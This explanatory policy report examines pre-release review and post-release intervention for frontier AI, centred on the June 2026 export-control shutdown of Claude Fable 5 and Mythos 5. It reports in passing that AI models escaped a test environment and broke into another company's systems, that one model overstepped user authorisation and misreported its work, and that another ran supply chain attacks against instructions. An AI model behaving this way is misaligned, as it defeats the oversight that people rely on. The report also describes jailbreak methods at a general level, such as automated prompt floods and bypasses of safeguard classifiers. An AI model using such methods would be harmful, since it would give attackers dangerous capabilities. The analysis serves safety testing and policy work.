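# Reviewing AI models before release or intervening afterwards: controlling dangerous capabilities and the cost of delay

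## What are pre-release review and post-release intervention?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Some of the abilities that make such a model useful, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work, could also help someone do serious harm. Governments and developers have two broad ways of dealing with this. Pre-release review means testing and assessing a model before the public can use it, whether by the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. Post-release intervention means any step that restricts, changes or withdraws a model already in use. It ranges from a developer adjusting a filter to a shutdown order, which is a government order whose effect is to take a released model offline. Two models from the US developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, went offline in June 2026 because of such an order.

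Every large developer does some pre-release review and some post-release intervention. People disagree about how much checking has to happen before release, who should do it, and whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a release.

### From training to public release

When an AI model finishes training, it is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, stored on the developer's computers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

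OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and OpenAI now keeps its frontier training off the live internet. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so it can stop the model before its own staff or customers rely on it. It has also paused training runs when it wanted more time.

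Internal use deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how OpenAI models with their guardrails off, one of them unreleased, got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A check at the point of public release would not have caught this. Requiring review before deployment also raises a legal difficulty, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), because internal systems may have no clear point of deployment. Staff can start by experimenting with a model and come to rely on it daily as they find more uses for it and grant it more permissions.

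To turn test results into decisions, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or checks apply. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. These definitions may change, since by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

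A developer may not release a model to everyone at once, even after it passes review. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a small vetted group, then widens access step by step. The early users are often trusted partners, organisations allowed to use a model before the public, usually so that they can find and fix security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used their early access to patch vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them. While access is this narrow, the developer can still reverse its decision fairly easily.

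A developer can also decide to withhold a model at the final stage before release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

After public release, the developer can block particular users, tighten safeguards, retrain the model or withdraw it, but it first has to notice that something is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the evidence into data on how customers integrate and use the model, data from the applications they build on it, and reports of incidents and their effects. Much of this evidence doesn't exist until people are using the model, which is the best general reason not to expect pre-release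 review to settle every question.

### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

How much anyone can do after release depends on where the weights are. Most of the strongest models run only on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can inspect users' requests and the model's answers, or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall those copies.

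Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes methods meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, such as filtering the training data or making the model "unlearn" a subject afterwards. Other safeguards operate outside the model, and the most important for this subject is the safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones.

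Fable 5, for example, uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one, according to Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

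Because the classifiers are separate from the weights, a developer can switch them off for some customers and leave them on for others. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned another version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. In September, it again split access, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

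A reviewer has to judge the model's weights together with its safeguards and intended users, rather than the model alone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities, but a reviewer could reasonably approve one for public release and refuse the other. The usual measure of danger is uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. Uplift also varies with the user, since the same answer about a software flaw may help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it.

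The weak point of the package is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Testers look hardest for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. The time that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the government's summary of the institute's first trends report, but they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. A safety case built on classifiers therefore depends on detection after release, however thorough the earlier review was.

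Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, and can often remove its learned restraint with further training. A reviewer therefore has to judge how the model would behave without these protections, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the bar for approving open-weight models could become prohibitively high.

### False clearance and false hold

A reviewer or regulator can mistakenly allow the release of a model that should have been held or better protected (a false clearance), or delay or withdraw a model that was safe enough to use (a false hold).

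Pre-release review tends to risk false holds. It delays every model under review, and most of the delay may fall on models that turn out to be fine. Post-release intervention tends to risk false clearances, since the public has the model while evidence about it is still coming in. But each approach can also produce the other error. A review that misses a dangerous ability produces a false clearance, perhaps one with a government's endorsement, and an official alarmed by a report about a released model may withdraw it even though it is no more dangerous than its rivals. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect both kinds of problem if the US government does not prepare. In some future cases, they argue, a crackdown will be the only tool available, and in others policymakers will have to accept a model that has already been released.

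With a given set of tests, reviewers who apply a stricter standard will clear fewer dangerous models but hold back more safe ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors. A longer review helps to the extent that it produces better evidence, which depends on the testing methods as much as on the time available.

The rules for a review also have to cover what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed reviewer will tend to let models through without finishing the review. If the developer must wait for an answer, the same shortage of staff delays models that are safe to release.

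### Who does the reviewing

Developers do most pre-release review because they have the weights, the computers and the people. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Those companies also gain from releasing early, which is the standard objection to leaving review to them.

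Outside evaluators partly address that objection. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, what it called "deep access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this can include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI tied the arrangement to a voluntary White House accord on AI safety that it and five other companies had signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This is much better access than evaluators used to get, but companies still choose who receives it.

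The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If classifiers were running during a test, the results would partly measure the classifiers, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them.

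CAISI is small for the task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the time, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on models. It had recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of the literature uses the older name.

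That British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to a UK government factsheet, it too tests models before and after deployment, and it passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time it had left the institute out, while OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials fear a wider protectionist turn among US companies.

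The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, is the newest and least transparent reviewer. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead agency for its classified tests. Those tests determine which models are "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's behind-the-scenes role to "a secret regulatory regime".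 If that comparison is fair, the government has more influence than the voluntary scheme suggests.

### The history before April 2026

Staged release goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-generating model named GPT-2 but, citing fears of misuse, published only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with federal officials but did not make release depend on their approval. MeriTalk dates the first federal testing agreements, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. The companies signed with the US AI Safety Institute, which, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* explains, was CAISI's name under Biden. President Trump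 rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty to share results. The institute continued under its new name and later renegotiated its agreements. In April 2026, companies that had tried Mythos Preview warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. By early May the White House was weighing a plan for government vetting of new models, and Hatheway describes one option that would have included the NSA among the overseers.

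## How did the US government come to shut off a released model in June 2026?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose voluntary review scheme gave officials no power to block a release. Ten days later, his administration used export-control law, which governs what US companies may send abroad, to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline after their release. Both became unavailable on the night of June 12. Mythos 5 returned in stages from June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Published counts of Fable 5's outage range from 18 to 20 days, partly because the government lifted its controls a day before the public regained access.

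### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by naming it a supply-chain risk, the first US company to receive that label. Anthropic and the administration then quarrelled over who could use Mythos. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials approved a list of 111 trusted organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of ties to China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over this kind of access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut the firm off without any such threat.

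Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself claims that officials explicitly approved the launch. The Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and found no significant problems, according to people quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a republished New York Times story.

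Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, raised the alarm. Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

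Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An administration official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the new model. Anthropic's side says the demand came in a call at about 1 p.m., when officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and cited only an unspecified threat to national security. The company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

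### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On paper, this was not an order to shut the models down. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some press reports said it also covered green-card holders, but the legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents.

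The order took effect immediately, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone, including Americans.

Officials seem to have wanted the models taken down. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that after reading the letter, Amodei called Lutnick back and pointed out that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. That goal also fits the demand officials had made that afternoon. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who now teaches at Georgia Tech, suggested in Scientific American that the administration may have wanted the full shutdown. The government had no direct power to recall a product, but the export rule gave it a way to have one withdrawn.

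### Two accounts of the danger

The fullest public case for the order came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently been the White House's AI czar and still advised the administration. In a June 13 social media post, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks thought a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable was plainly serious. He also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

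Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few simple software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, the company acknowledged that in one case Amazon's researchers had also got the model to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. But every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws. In the company's view, the technique had unlocked only some of the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution, and none of the dangerous abilities.

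The public evidence favours Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things. The detailed comparison is the company's own, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask. Several officials told the New York Times that the report was misleading because the abilities it presented as alarming were ones GPT-5.5 also had. Cybersecurity experts made much the same point in an open letter to the administration.

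That comparison does not fully address the officials' worry, though. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. A harmless bypass of the safeguards might be the first sign that a harmful one is possible. An administration official told Axios that rival models did not count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. To justify the order on this basis, the government would need evidence that the technique, or something close to it, could give users access to the stronger abilities. A US official said that the government had run its own tests but did not describe the results.

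The claim that Amodei refused combines two requests. Anthropic appears to have declined to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It is much less clear whether the company also declined to repair the safeguards. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and would do nothing about it, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Even a fully cooperative company would have struggled to diagnose and fix the problem in 90 minutes, and the eventual repair, a new safeguard classifier, took roughly two weeks.

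### How an export rule reached an AI model

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS usually controls a product by assigning it to a category on a published list. It can move faster by sending an "is informed" letter that privately notifies one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or a chance to comment. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

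Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies the two grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

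The second ground is much narrower than the order. Lutnick cited a rule about the military intelligence services of particular countries, but the order restricted everyone from Canadian programmers to British officials. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

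Commerce also needed a theory of what Anthropic was exporting. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, but Fable 5's users received only answers to their prompts, not the weights.

For years BIS had treated that kind of remote use as outside export control. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, said that a company exports nothing when it lets a foreigner use software over the internet without handing over technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which merely potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote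 Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access to controlled items under export law, which suggests that members thought the law did not already cover it.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter how he got around this, so legal scholars worked out what Commerce might argue. One possible argument is that the risk of distillation makes access to the model amount to a release of the model itself. Anthropic has often complained about foreign laboratories copying its models in this way. Harvard Law Review objects that the regulations treat ordinary software differently. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

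In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers another legal basis. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export. That could justify restricting dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify this way, since most people do not ask Fable 5 about hacking, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Commerce would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so the legal question again depends on the factual dispute over the bypass.

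Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The government's position looks defensible for foreign employees who handle the weights but weak for customers who only type prompts. The order amounted to a shutdown because those customers lost access.

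On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions, published in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of military-intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would persuade the Commerce Department to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging-technology provision requires.

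### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from certain controls.

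Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyers announced the dismissal on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore left open whether Commerce can treat remote use of a model as an export.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington within two days of the shutdown and met Commerce officials on June 15. The first talks ended without agreement. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and it had to make more. Co-founder Tom Brown, who could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, handled much of the negotiation, and agency heads approved the changes one after another.

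On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The approval covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It also exempted their foreign-national employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 was the version with more safeguards, but Lutnick kept the restrictions on it, presumably because far more people could use it.

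Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". The US official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes sounds less favorable, but a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a gap that a reviewer wants closed.

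Sobhan (2026) reports the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

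Anthropic published a longer list of commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5*:

- It will give government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers.
- It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
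- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

These promises cover much more than the flaw Amazon found, but they are vague. For instance, Anthropic did not say how long early access would last or who decides whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify.

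Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. On June 12, officials spoke of a cyberweapon, while Anthropic described routine defensive work. An agreed scale would have given them more specific questions to argue about.

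The episode had already affected another developer. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Commerce had not sent OpenAI a licensing letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

### What the outage did to users

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The model had been public for less than four days, so that figure is better read as its potential audience than as the number of people who depended on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and most customers could return to the ones they had used the week before. The shutdown was harder on businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their work. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that it could not regain any competitive position it lost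 during a suspension. Legion was seeking an injunction and had every reason to describe the harm strongly, but its Canadian developers did lose a tool that their work relied on.

Security teams' loss of access also harmed the public. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June. Mozilla, for instance, had used early access to Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in one version of Firefox. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

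The order covered foreign nationals at Anthropic who needed the models for their jobs. The company's foreign staff waited two weeks for an exemption covering Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, in the longer run, make it harder for US laboratories to recruit abroad.

Allied governments had no part in the dispute and little influence over how it ended. The UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access. The European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European lawmakers began calling Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. The EU's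 cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not start testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, more than two months after Lutnick lifted the controls.

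## What can testing before release find, and does more time help?

The Commerce Department tested Fable 5 and found no significant problems, but Amazon's researchers then got past some of its safeguards. The government's testers may have had too little time, or it may be that no review of a practical length would have found everything that outsiders later did. Evidence from other models suggests that extra time helps a lot with some parts of a review and hardly at all with others.

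### The steps of a review

Testers first need access to a version of the model with weakened safeguards, to measure its abilities, and to the version the public will get, to attack its safeguards. For example, the UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

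The time available for testing varies widely. Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, the US government asks developers for their most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four organisations with "deep access" to OpenAI, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. But Apollo is studying how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally, so its four months are a poor guide to how long a check on a single release should take.

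The next tests measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows why some of these now have to be long. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set, so the exercise could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. OpenAI also ran campaigns lasting several days in which Sol looked for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of attacks, but never built a complete one. OpenAI took this as evidence that Sol's cyber capability was High rather than Critical.

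Outside testers also run their own exercises. The security company Irregular set Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19. The UK AISI gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but noted that real company networks are larger and more complicated.

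A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. Evaluators try to do this through elicitation, which includes rewriting the model's instructions, allowing it more computing power, and improving its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the measures developers typically promise in their policies.

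The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives unusually direct evidence of how much extra testing time can help. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also needed about 13% as much text processing as a basic one to reach the same 25% success rate. Testers who skipped those two weeks would have underestimated both what the model could do and how little processing it needed.

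Other testers, known as red teams, attack the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AISI's red team asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. When the model refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the model eventually gave them a recipe.

The testers then report what they found, the developer repairs it, and the testers should try again, but they don't always manage to. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A longer review could have allowed time for that check.

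Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Outside testers can influence the decision through their findings but have no vote.

### How long safeguards hold out

The UK AISI's jailbreaking times, mentioned earlier, come from tests of two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. The experts used a publicly known attack on the first but had to invent a new one for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

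This progress is uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who heads AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and thinks the gains have come more from companies' investment in particular safeguards than from smarter models. Attackers have also kept improving.

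Expert testers seem able to jailbreak even well-defended models within hours. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to GPT-5.6's launch. Some took only hours to find, although AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the defences.

If experts can break almost any model within a day or so, a short test is enough to show that a jailbreak exists. More time is useful for measuring how much harder the next jailbreak is to find after each repair. Seeing that trend takes several rounds of attack and repair, and each round takes the developer's time as well as the testers'.

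OpenAI put a great deal of effort into such rounds for GPT-5.6. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of finding weaknesses and strengthening the system. Automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and these hours are for the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The searches would take one A100 about 80 years, but 10,000 of them could finish in three days, so the figure is a measure of effort and shows very little about delay. Human experts also attacked the model, and they continued during the limited preview that began on June 26.

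That effort probably made the safeguards stronger. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that none of the attacks met that standard against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, even after more than $14,000 of searching. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

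FAR.AI and AISI reached very different results on GPT-5.6 partly because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and knew something about the defences. OpenAI also kept repairing the model until launch, and FAR.AI tested it after that. When a model resists a fixed set of attacks, the result is good evidence that it can resist those attacks but weak evidence that it can resist new ones invented by a skilled person.

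For less than $300 each, a reviewer using published techniques could have found serious weaknesses in two of the four models. The first few days of competent testing are probably worth much more than the days that follow, and models whose developers have done the least would benefit most.

### Why extra time buys less and less

Users soon outnumber any test team. OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming on GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. If 100,000 people try a new model for three minutes each, they have spent as long on it. At least three groups of researchers said they had broken GPT-5's safeguards within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Two of them got instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are widely known, so their results are better evidence about the safeguards than about any new danger.

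Rare failures are especially hard to find by testing for longer. Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 10,000 randomly chosen conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Doubling the number of conversations raises the chance to only about 18%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 300,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures in that time. Testers can improve their odds by looking where failures are likely, but only if they have some idea of what to look for.

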